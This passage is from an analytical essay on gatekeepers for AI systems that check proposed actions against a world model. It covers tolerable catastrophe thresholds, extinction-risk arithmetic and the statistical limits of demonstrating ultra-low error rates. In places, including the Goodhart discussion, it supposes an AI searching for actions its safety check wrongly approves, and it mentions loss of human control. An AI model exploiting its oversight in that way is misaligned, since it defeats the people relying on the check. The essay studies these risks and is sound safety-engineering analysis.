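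A gatekeeper's influence could vary in a similar way. Suppose grid operators have rules, based on long experience, about which changes are acceptable. If the gatekeeper may approve only changes that satisfy these rules, the rules could stop some of the world model's false approvals. If it may also approve changes the rules forbid, the world model could be the only reason to think those changes are safe. The second arrangement is more tempting because an AI system is less useful if it can do only what the operators would have done anyway.

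### Checks that may not be independent

Designers could add several safeguards that look independent of the world model but might leave its influence total, or nearly so.

A second model trained on the same data can reveal a false approval only if it does not make the same mistake. Suppose each model wrongly approves one in every thousand unsafe actions. If their errors are independent, both approve the same unsafe action about once in a million. But if 30% of each model's errors come from gaps in the shared data that mislead both models, both will be wrong about three times in ten thousand, 300 times as often. For example, if the data contain no case in which generators failed to control the voltage, neither model can learn from the data what happens next. The second model is still worth having because it can catch errors that arose by chance in training. But its agreement is weak evidence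 about conditions missing from the data, and a model that another team built from different measurements would be a better check.

An official who must sign off on every action, but relies only on the model's output, cannot catch a false approval. The official could refuse actions with narrow safety margins, which might prevent some accidents, but the margins also come from the model, and programmers could get the same effect by tightening the specification. An experienced grid engineer might do better by noticing that a predicted voltage is implausible. That would be independent evidence, though it would help only with mistakes that look strange to an engineer. The FDA likewise gives a lower rating to software that advises clinicians because the clinician has other information about the patient. Merely having a human in the loop would not be enough for the lower rating.

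Running the proof through ten verifiers instead of one does not prevent false approvals caused by errors in the world model. If each verifier misses one invalid proof in a hundred and their faults are independent, the chance that all ten accept an invalid proof is 10⁻²⁰. But if the world model wrongly implies that an action is safe, the proof can be valid, and all ten verifiers should accept it.

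Test data usually bear on the model in general and not on one particular action, so good results on new data raise the model's credibility but do not lower its influence. Such tests could still reveal, before deployment, that the model is prone to false approvals. Data that engineers used to fit the model are much less likely to reveal this. In an extreme case, a formula with ten adjustable coefficients can fit any ten measurements exactly, so the perfect fit is no evidence that it will predict the next one.

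The FDA accepts that good calibration results, meaning a close fit to the data engineers used to adjust a model, can sometimes support the model's credibility. This is reasonable because a model that cannot match the data even after adjustment is clearly wrong. For learned models, the FDA separates training and tuning data from the later testing phase. It also avoids calling the tuning stage "validation", a term some AI developers use for it.

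After the 1996 blackout in western North America, Kosterev and colleagues changed the grid model until it reproduced the recordings of the event. Its agreement with those recordings was then no longer a strong test. The next disturbance could provide one if the engineers did not adjust the model again before comparing it with the new recordings.

### Why a proof adds no evidence about the world

A gatekeeper's proof holds only relative to the world model. The proof would be valid whether or not real generators control the voltage as the model assumes, so finding it gives no evidence about whether they do.

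Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 1% chance that the model misrepresents voltage control. The AI then proves that, according to the model, the action keeps every voltage within its limits. The engineer should still think the chance of misrepresentation is 1%.

The proof is still useful, although it can't show that the model should be trusted. Before the AI found it, the engineer may not have known what the model implied for all the possible starting conditions, and ordinary simulations might have missed a dangerous one. Anyone who already trusts the model therefore has a good reason to be more confident in the action.

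A theorem about a power grid depends on claims about generators, weather and human operators as well as on the axioms of mathematics, and any of those claims may be untrue. A theorem of pure mathematics depends only on the axioms. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is greater than 2, and no physical event could make it false.

A gatekeeper responding to an oscillation would also have only minutes to find its proof, and proofs about large physical systems with uncertain starting conditions are difficult in themselves. If a controller needed only one proof before deployment, there could be much more time to find it.

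### How cheaper proofs move the burden to the world model

A safety case can fail through a mistake in the reasoning or a mistake in the world model. If each has a chance of about one in a thousand, machine checking can remove nearly all of the first risk and cut the total by about half. Almost all of the remaining risk then comes from the model, and better provers cannot reduce it. Ammann describes this concentration of trust in the 2026 Safeguarded AI thesis.

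Making proofs easier to find could increase the number of false approvals. Suppose that an AI proposes 10,000 actions in a year, and that the world model implies that 9,000 of them are safe but is wrong about nine. A weak prover that finds proofs for a random fifth of the 9,000 would approve 1,800 actions, of which about two would be unsafe. A perfect prover would approve all 9,000, including the nine unsafe ones, which would make the system five times as useful but expose people to about five times as many accidents. The weak prover would approve fewer unsafe actions only because it approved fewer actions overall. It would be no better at telling safe actions from unsafe ones than the operator who drew lots.

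The real effect might be somewhat worse than this. If proofs are hardest to find for unusual actions, and world models are most often wrong about them, a weak prover would accidentally screen out a disproportionate share of the false approvals. It is hard to say how strong this effect would be, but designers should not assume that a better prover makes a gatekeeper safer overall.

On the other hand, easier proofs could help engineers improve the world model. They could use the time they save to audit its assumptions, and they could derive many more predictions from it to compare with measurements. For instance, they might prove that, according to the model, any oscillation after a routine switching operation must die out within 20 seconds. If the real grid then oscillates for a minute, they learn from a harmless event that the model is wrong.

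## Catastrophic consequences and the error rate they would allow

Someone has to decide how often even a good world model may be wrong, and the answer depends on how much harm a false approval could do. The FDA presents a three-level scale of consequence whose top level, high, covers serious injury or death. That scale would give the same rating to an implant that could kill one patient and an AI action that could kill a billion people.

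### One grade for very different harms

This rarely matters for medical devices, because an implant can harm only the people who have it. The harm from an AI system is not limited in this way. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes possible outcomes of losing control of AI that range from non-catastrophic harm to human extinction. Engineers could therefore agree on the grade "high" and still disagree by a factor of billions about the number of deaths.

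A finer scale would help only a little. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes an international standard for electronic safety systems that sorts harm into four grades. Minor injuries are "negligible", major injuries "marginal", one death "critical" and several deaths "catastrophic". The top grade therefore covers everything from two deaths to eight billion. If each grade covered a tenfold range of deaths, the scale would need ten grades to get from a single death to the whole of humanity.

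A risk matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, a problem Cox (2008) calls range compression in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*. He found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. JPT's *Risk management*, a review of how the oil industry uses risk matrices, also lists range compression among their known deficiencies. The 30 papers it examined all promoted matrices as best practice.

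Cox studied matrices that combine frequency with severity, whereas the ASME matrix combines influence with consequence, so his percentages do not apply to it. But the ASME matrix also sorts a wide range of quantities into a few grades, which is what causes range compression.

Cox also shows that a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose one world model alone decides whether to take an action that could kill one person. A second model helps decide on an action that could kill a million, but an independent test catches nine in ten of its false approvals. The matrix would rate the consequence as high in both cases, but the first model has more influence, so the matrix would require more evidence for it. But if both models give false approvals equally often, the second causes 100,000 times as many deaths on average.

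In defence of the ASME standard, engineers can always justify more rigour than the matrix suggests, and Cox concludes that people should use matrices with caution, not abandon them. But when a gatekeeper's influence and the consequence of an error are both high, designers already aim for the top grade on each credibility factor, such as a "statistically relevant" number of test samples, and the standard defines no higher grade. Adding six more grades of consequence would not change this unless somebody also defined six more grades of evidence.

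The FDA recommends counting the probability of harm as well as its severity when grading a consequence. This can lower a grade, but high is still the top grade. This probability is the chance that a wrong approval leads to disaster, which might be one in a hundred if the grid usually absorbs the disturbance. It does not include the chance that the model gives a wrong approval in the first place.

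### Harm that leaves no chance to learn

Besides the number of deaths, the scale leaves out whether people can recover from an accident and learn from it. After most accidents, they repair the damage, investigate the cause and change the design. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that the failure rate later fell below 0.4% per decade. They credit a deeper theoretical understanding of engineering. That is probably right, but the engineers who developed the theory also had many collapsed bridges to check it against.

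*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". After such an event, people might know exactly which assumption in the world model had been false and still be unable to correct it. The error rate would therefore have to be low enough on the first day of use, when engineers have the least experience with the system.

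Irreversibility and severity do not always occur together. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of computer viruses, which have long been able to spread almost irreversibly without causing the internet to collapse. A blackout that killed thousands of people could be catastrophic but still leave everyone else able to rebuild. Suppose a flawed world model approves one action a year that kills 10,000 people. The flaw causes 10,000 deaths if the operators can switch off the gatekeeper after the first accident, but 100,000 over ten years if they can no longer switch it off.

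Near misses can partly replace accidents as a source of lessons, but only if people treat them as warnings. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Hot gas had damaged seals on earlier flights without causing a disaster, but Feynman argued that this didn't guarantee the next flight would be safe unless engineers completely understood the danger. Similarly, a gatekeeper could approve a million actions without harm and still have a flaw that later causes a catastrophe.

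### From a grade to a number

Replacing the grade with a number avoids range compression. The condition below comes from neither the ASME standard nor the guaranteed-safe AI proposals. It is an additional formalisation, and it needs only elementary probability. It has four quantities:

- *q* is the chance, per action, of a catastrophic false approval.
- *n* is the number of actions per year.
- *w* is the chance that nothing else stops the dangerous action.
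- *T* is the highest yearly probability of catastrophe that people are willing to tolerate.

If errors on different actions are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − (1 − *qw*)ⁿ. When this chance is small, it is almost exactly *n* times *q* times *w*, so the requirement is

n · q · w ≤ T

If the world model has total influence, *w* = 1. An operator who cancels actions at random does not change *w*, because the cancellations only reduce the number of actions, which *n* accounts for. Equipment that limits the damage after an action makes fewer false approvals catastrophic, so it lowers *q*.

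Suppose the gatekeeper handles a million actions a year, or about one every 32 seconds, and people will tolerate a one-in-a-million yearly chance of catastrophe. With total influence,

q ≤ 10⁻⁶ / 10⁶ = 10⁻¹²

The world model may then give a catastrophic false approval at most once in a trillion actions. If an independent sensor stopped 99% of the dangerous actions, *w* would be 0.01 and the limit would rise to one in ten billion.

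*q* differs from the fraction of dangerous actions that the model may miss, which also depends on how many proposed actions are dangerous. If one proposed action in a million would be catastrophic, the model could approve one in a million of those and still meet the limit. If one in a hundred would be, it could approve only one in ten billion of them. The share of dangerous proposals depends on the AI that makes them. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure of harm may work well in ordinary situations but fail once a system optimises against it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. They are discussing safety specifications, but something similar could happen with a world model. An AI that searches hard for useful actions the gatekeeper will approve might find the very actions the model is wrong about.

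The condition can also be stricter than necessary, because *n·q·w* is only an upper limit on the yearly probability, and the true probability can be much lower when errors are related. In the extreme case, a single flaw makes the model wrong about every action in a year or about none. The number of actions then makes no difference, and a *q* of one in a million would be enough. Errors in real models are probably only partly related, so designers who wanted a more lenient limit would need evidence of how their model's errors cluster.

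Adding up the risk across all actions matters because the risk of each action can look acceptable by itself. *Managing Inherent Risk* (2026), a paper about defence systems, distinguishes the risk of a single harmful event from the aggregated risk. It argues that an open context requires assessing the aggregated risk, because nobody can foresee every event and deal with each one separately.

The same arithmetic applies to the safety specification. In the grid example, the specification allowed up to a one in ten thousand chance of a cascade of disconnections. If each of a million actions a year came just under that limit, there could be about 100 cascades a year, even with a perfect world model and valid proofs. To keep the yearly chance at one in a million, the limit would have to be below one in a trillion per action, and errors in the model would use up part of the same allowance.

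### How the original bound compares

The bound that Dalrymple and colleagues give, (1 − ε)ⁿ, was about 90% for a year of decisions at five-minute intervals, with a one-in-a-million chance ε per step that the world model is wrong. With a million steps, it falls to

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

If the chance of a catastrophic error is at most one in a million per step, and the AI takes a million steps a year, the guaranteed chance of staying safe for a year is only about 37%. Over ten years at the same pace, it falls to about 0.005%. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which studies how weaker AI systems could supervise stronger ones, describes the same exponential decline and suggests measuring the half-life of human control. In this example, the guaranteed chance falls to one half after about 693,000 steps, or a little over eight months.

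*q* includes only catastrophic errors, whereas ε also includes harmless ones. If one model error in a thousand were catastrophic, *q* would be one in a billion and the yearly chance of catastrophe about 0.1%. That is far lower than 63%, but still a thousand times the tolerable level in the example. Designers who could not show that most model errors were harmless would have to reduce ε itself to one in a trillion.

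### Limits from aviation and nuclear power

The formula does not help anyone choose *T*. Other industries have faced this choice for decades, and many of their regulators set risk thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines these thresholds as limits on acceptable risk, stated in terms of the likelihood and severity of harm.

They report that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For a gatekeeper that runs all year, or 8,760 hours, this rate would give a *T* of about nine in a million. (Aviation also has a rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable.) But a plane crash kills at most several hundred people. A global catastrophe would be far worse, so allowing it at the same frequency would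 repeat the mistake of the three-step scale.

For British nuclear plants, the risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in ten thousand per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. The range between the two is useful because a regulator can ask for further improvements there without banning the plant. But these limits apply to each individual's risk, so they would permit a one-in-a-million chance that an accident kills everyone.

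Dalrymple and colleagues refer to societal risk curves, which avoid this problem by setting a maximum yearly frequency for accidents of each size. Suppose a curve allows an accident with ten deaths once in 10,000 years and requires accidents with ten times as many deaths to be ten times rarer. If the curve extended to eight billion deaths, it would allow extinction with a yearly probability of about 10⁻¹³. A steeper curve, for a society that especially dislikes large accidents, would allow a far lower probability. Probably no one who drew such a curve for dams or chemical plants meant it to extend that far, but drawing one at least requires people to state what they would accept at each level of harm.

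The risk that is tolerable for a single event is also a poor guide to the error rate a gatekeeper can be allowed, because a gatekeeper makes many decisions. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* recounts a story, which it calls apocryphal, that the physicist Arthur Compton supported the first nuclear test in 1945 because he and his colleagues had put the chance of igniting the atmosphere below 3 in 100,000. Even if that chance is acceptable once, a gatekeeper that took it a million times would almost certainly cause a catastrophe.

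### Limits proposed for AI

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no major jurisdiction has publicly determined an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI, and that some new uses of AI have no accident record from which to derive one. The paper calls for a public process similar to the one that produced aviation's limit of one in a billion. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that, without an accepted limit, AI developers can apply safety engineering terms to thresholds that nobody can verify.

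Companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which trigger extra safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that these thresholds show that harm is possible but often neglect the circumstances that determine how likely it is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance as a numerical probability and severity. Capability thresholds are easier to test, which is a good reason to use them, but they do not provide a value for *T*.

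Wasil and colleagues use one in 100,000 as an illustrative threshold for a widespread loss of control that could lead to extinction. They do not say whether this is per year or per system, which makes a large difference. Their threshold for AI-driven misinformation that seriously threatens democratic institutions is one in 10,000, only ten times more lenient. They stress that the figures are examples, but the small gap suggests that range compression can easily return even when people write down probabilities.

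Stuart Russell, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, has proposed stricter limits. In *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Koch reports that Russell suggested society might accept a one in 100 million risk of extinction from AI, comparable to the risk from an asteroid. In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Russell gave a range from one in 100 million to one in a billion. He started by treating a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year as acceptable, whereas Koch reports that figure as one in a million.

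Russell argues persuasively that the limit for extinction should be stricter than the limit for a meltdown, but it is less clear how much stricter. Extinction would kill 800,000 times as many people as a meltdown with 10,000 victims, yet his range is only 10 to 100 times stricter than the meltdown figure beside it. The meltdown figure is also uncertain. Wasil and colleagues note that US reactor designs must show an expected frequency of core damage below one in 10,000 years, which is a thousand times more lenient than one in ten million.

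Another approach is to compare the gatekeeper with what would happen without it. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports expert estimates of a 0.3% chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. The 2050 estimate averages roughly 0.08% a year. If a gatekeeper replaced AI systems this dangerous, even a *T* of one in 10,000 would be a large improvement.

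This argument has some force, because refusing to deploy an imperfect gatekeeper does not remove other AI systems. But it makes the tolerable risk depend on how reckless everyone else is. Ziosi and colleagues warn that shifting baselines can let the total risk rise without anyone noticing. The baseline is also hard to establish. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), estimates of the chance of "doom" range from 99.99% to below the chance of a nuclear holocaust, and people use the word to mean different things.

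### Is expected loss the right measure for extinction?

Expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, seems to offer a way to derive *T* instead of borrowing it. Gowers (2026) uses this reasoning in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* to argue that safety research by mathematicians is worthwhile. He calculates that if they could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. By the same arithmetic, a yearly extinction risk of one in a million means about 8,000 expected deaths a year. Reducing that to one expected death a year would require a *T* of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

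This measure is attractive because it gives every life the same weight and does not let people dismiss a danger just because it is improbable. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly argues that an event with low probability but very high severity can be as worrying as a likelier one. There is also a precedent for putting figures on disasters that have not happened. The US government has long required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This could work well for a blackout or a large cyberattack, but it would not work for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay the claim or receive the money.

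One objection is that counting deaths leaves out most of what extinction would destroy. A one-in-a-million yearly chance that everyone dies has the same expected death toll, 8,000 a year, as a separate one-in-a-million yearly chance of death for each of eight billion people. But humanity would survive losing about 8,000 people every year to the separate risks, while the shared risk would usually kill nobody but carries a small chance of ending humanity permanently. If the shared risk is worse, the reason must be something other than expected deaths.

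The calculation could also include future generations. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, describes risk as the product of a hazard, the value exposed to it and the vulnerability of what is exposed. He writes that the largest exposure is all human life until the sun burns out. If eight billion people were alive at any given time over the next five billion years, each living 80 years, there would be about 5 × 10¹⁷ lives. Keeping the expected loss to one life a year would then require a *T* of 2 × 10⁻¹⁸.

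Benthall is sceptical of where such reasoning leads. He thinks more mundane losses are far likelier and that "AI" is too imprecise a term for the hazard. His complaint about precision seems right. If nobody knows a probability within a factor of a thousand, multiplying it by an enormous number gives an enormous number that is just as uncertain. But the exposure may still be large, and people who care about future generations can accept his criticism of the probability without changing their view of what is at stake.

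The opposite objection is that expected loss could permit too much risk once people also count benefits. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) asks what probability of extinction a benevolent planner would tolerate in exchange for faster economic growth. As a crude illustration, suppose AI would double the value of everybody's life if it went well. A planner who cared only about the expected value of present lives would accept any one-time extinction risk below 50%, because a 50% chance of twice the value breaks even. Most people would find this appalling. A planner who thought extra wealth matters less to people who are already well off would accept a lower risk, but the limit would still depend on how large the planner assumed the benefits to be. Dan Hendrycks warns in *AI Frontiers* that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to bring about a cosmos of blissful AIs.

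If no benefit justifies any risk of extinction, then *T* is zero and *q* must be zero as well, so the gatekeeper could never approve an action with any chance of catastrophe. Refusing every action is also risky, because the backup controller might fail.

A more workable answer is to set separate limits for different levels of harm, with a particularly strict one for irreversible catastrophes. Koessler and colleagues observe that thresholds based on several pairs of likelihood and severity are much more common than thresholds based on a single expected value. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under great uncertainty. They describe an alternative from climate planning, in which analysts test each option against many plausible futures instead of optimising for an average one. Such testing could show whether a design is acceptable under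 several of the values of *T* that people defend, though it would not settle which value to use.

The allowed error rate depends heavily on which limit is chosen. The table's figures are for a million actions a year and total influence, with each limit treated as yearly.

| Basis for the limit | *T* per year | Largest allowed *q* |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than the experts' forecast to 2050 | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
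| UK nuclear, edge of "unacceptable" | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Illustrative threshold for loss of control | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹¹ |
| US aviation rate, running all year | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 9 × 10⁻¹² |
| UK nuclear, "broadly acceptable" | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹² |
| Russell's range for extinction | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻¹⁵ |
| One expected death a year, present people only | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One expected life a year, future people included | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2 × 10⁻²⁴ |

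Even the most lenient limit allows less than one catastrophic false approval in a billion actions, and demonstrating a lower error rate takes more trials. If nobody can show that a world model meets the limit in the first row, it makes little difference which of the other rows is correct. The philosophical dispute may therefore matter less in practice than the fourteen orders of magnitude between the limits suggest.

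Who chooses *T* could matter more. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds, but for now they would use thresholds only to inform decisions, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. They also warn that a numerical limit may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. That incentive would be especially strong with a gatekeeper, because a company that claimed an error rate of one in a trillion when the true rate was one in a billion would probably see no catastrophe for centuries, so experience would be unlikely to expose the mistake in time.

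## How small an error rate testing can demonstrate

At a million actions a year, a world model has about a 90% chance of running for a century without a catastrophe if its catastrophic error rate is one in a billion actions, and a 99.99% chance if the rate is one in a trillion. A century of clean operation would therefore provide almost no evidence about which of the two rates the model has.

The argument that nobody can demonstrate a low enough rate has five premises:

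1. A world model with total influence may give a catastrophic false approval less than once in a billion actions, and perhaps less than once in a trillion.
2. Nobody can run enough trials to show a rate that low by testing alone.
3. Trials under ordinary conditions are weak evidence about actions that nobody has taken before.
4. An AI that searches for approvals will find the model's errors more often than testers do.
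5. No other evidence about the world model is strong enough to make up the difference.

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI have most to say against the claim about other evidence. The statistical claim is much harder to dispute.

### Counting failure-free trials

A system with error rate *q* gets through *n* independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nq) when *q* is small. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below *q*, testers need enough trials that a system with that rate would pass only 5% of the time:

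e^(−nq) = 0.05, so n ≈ 3/q

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a *q* of 10⁻¹², it requires three trillion trials without a failure, which would take three million years at a million actions a year.

Making fewer decisions does not shorten the test. A gatekeeper that makes a tenth as many decisions is allowed ten times the error rate per decision, but it also collects trials a tenth as fast, so the test still takes 3/*T* years, where *T* is the tolerable yearly chance of catastrophe. At the most lenient limit in the previous section, 8 × 10⁻⁴, that is 3,750 years. The trials would also have to be real actions that could cause a catastrophe if the model were wrong, so the gatekeeper could fail the test only by causing one.

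Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did similar calculations at NASA for aircraft control software. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, the expected wait for a single failure is ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years. With 10,000 copies on test at once, the wait is still 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing of software but recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

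Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives only one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. A gatekeeper for rare decisions doesn't qualify, even though a computer can run its world model quickly, because a trial has to include what the real grid does after the action, and nobody can speed that up.

Testers could replace the real grid with a simulated one. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back on two decades of this debate, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the "oracle" that judges whether each result is correct can be trusted. For a gatekeeper, the oracle would have to correctly predict how the real world responds to an action, so anyone who had one could use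 it as the world model.

Fixing errors as testing reveals them improves reliability less and less. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives test data from a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total test time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. This happens because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving rarer ones that are harder to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

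### Even odds

The rule of three describes how a bad system would fare in a test. What people usually want to know is how likely the system is to keep working. Littlewood and Strigini calculated this for an observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate. In a version with separate trials, the observer treats every value of *q* between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a flat prior. After *n* trials without a failure, the probability that the next *m* will also succeed is

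∫(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dq / ∫(1 − q)ⁿ dq = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

If *m* equals *n*, this probability is almost exactly one half. So after ten years without a false approval, this observer would have only even odds of another ten. To believe that the chance of a failure next year was one in a million, the observer would need to have seen a million years without a failure.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that such complete ignorance is rather unrealistic. For a gatekeeper, the flat prior gives only a one-in-a-trillion chance that the error rate is below one in a trillion, and an engineer who believed that would have no reason to build it. But suppose a more optimistic observer requires an even chance of running for a million hours without a failure, and testers have seen a thousand. Littlewood and Strigini show that the observer can conclude that the system meets the requirement only by having believed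 so, or very nearly, before the test began. In one of their examples, the observer already gave it a 46% chance of lasting a million hours.

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent, which can make the model look more reliable than it is. If a model is wrong only about heatwaves, a million successful actions in mild weather provide no evidence about the error. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied the protection system of a nuclear plant and found that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. Software with an unacceptable failure rate can still be very likely to pass a long test.

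Two models that each fail once in a million would fail together once in a trillion only if their errors were independent, and testing can hardly show that they are. Butler and Finelli consider two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, both programs would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they really fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it. Butler and Finelli also cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

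### Starting with a strong belief

Engineers usually know something about a world model before testing it, so it would be unfair to judge the model by trials alone. Conservative Bayesian inference includes this prior knowledge without exaggerating it. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) is an early paper on this method. Assessors state only the few beliefs they can justify, rather than choosing a probability for every possible error rate. They then calculate the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with those beliefs and the test results.

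Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the US had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe. If an assessor is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles are enough. With 10% prior confidence, the requirement rises to 476 million.

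For a record without failures, their theorem gives approximately

n = ln[ c(1 − θ) / (θ(1 − c)) ] / (p − ε)

Here *p* is the error rate that the assessor wants to rule out, *c* is the confidence required, ε is the stricter rate that the designers aimed for, and θ is the assessor's confidence before the test that they achieved it. If *p* is 10⁻¹² for a gatekeeper, ε is 10⁻¹⁴ and θ is 90%, it takes about 750 billion trials to reach 95% confidence that the error rate is below *p*. That is a quarter of what the rule of three requires, but it would still take 750,000 years.

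Ten years of operation without an error would raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to about 90.00009%. If the assessor had started at 95%, the formula would require no trials. At these error rates, almost all the confidence comes from the prior belief, so the important question is what could justify that belief.

Zhao and colleagues suggest counting how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be free of dangerous faults. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eighteen successes in a row would give 95%. But a world model counts as a success here only if its error rate is one in a trillion or less, and confirming that for each of the eighteen would take millions of years of operation.

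Conservative inference also shows how much a flat prior can overstate a system's reliability. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate how many successes an assessor needs to be 99% sure that the next 46 uses will succeed. The answer is 4,602 with a flat prior, but about 47,000 if the assessor commits to only a few features of that prior and assumes the worst about the rest. They conclude that demonstrating ultra-high reliability is often infeasible, and that the conservative method's results will depend heavily on the prior beliefs people put into it.

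This does not rule out measuring the reliability of software. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can do so in at least one meaningful case, and in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini objected to readers who thought their work set a fixed numerical limit. The failure rate that engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence. Demonstrating a rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no failures, which may be quite feasible, while a rate below one in a trillion takes about 3 trillion.

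### From familiar conditions to new ones

Even three trillion trials would demonstrate the error rate only for actions like the ones tested. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much more testing a self-driving car needs when it moves to a new city after 69 million clean miles in the old one. The car needs no more testing if the assessor is certain that the new city is no more dangerous for it, another 19 million miles if the assessor is 99% sure, and another 170 million, more than twice the original test, if the assessor is 80% sure.

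More driving in the old city helps only up to a point. After that, a spotless record there begins to suggest that the old city is unusually easy, so the new city requires more testing. The same calculation applies if the car stays in the same city but gets new software. Engineers would face a similar doubt after every update to a world model, and an action nobody has ever taken could differ from past actions far more than one city differs from another. Using the gatekeeper also changes the world it describes. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers, who might become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them.

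Grid operators have decades of historical records, but these cannot simply replace trials. Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023) prove in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* that records of what people happened to do cannot certify a digital twin as correct without strong further assumptions. A digital twin is a simulation meant to predict how a real process will respond to interventions. They call it correct if, for every sequence of actions, the outcomes it predicts have the same probabilities as the real ones. The usual assumption is that no unrecorded factor influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. This may be false for a grid, because experienced operators may couple two lines only when something they notice but never write down tells them that it will work.

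Records can still show that a twin is wrong. The method of Cornish and colleagues extends a classical result by the economist Charles Manski. Suppose, with invented numbers, that operators coupled the lines in 60% of past oscillations, and that voltages stayed within limits in 90% of those cases. If they had coupled the lines every time, the success rate would have been at least 54%, if all the other cases had gone wrong, and at most 94%, if they had all gone well. A twin that predicts 97% must therefore be wrong, but one that predicts 80% might be right.

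This test works however many hidden factors there are. Cornish and colleagues used it on the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body, with records of patients in intensive care. But the range is as wide as the share of cases in which people took a different action. For an action that nobody has ever taken, the range is 0% to 100%, so the records cannot rule out any prediction.

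Another option is to run the gatekeeper silently, with human operators still in charge, and record what it would have approved. This is safe, but when the operators do something else, nobody sees what the approved action would have done. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a similar difficulty with a monitor that can stop a self-driving car. If the car brakes and nothing bad happens, analysts have to simulate what would have happened without braking, and the result depends on their simulator.

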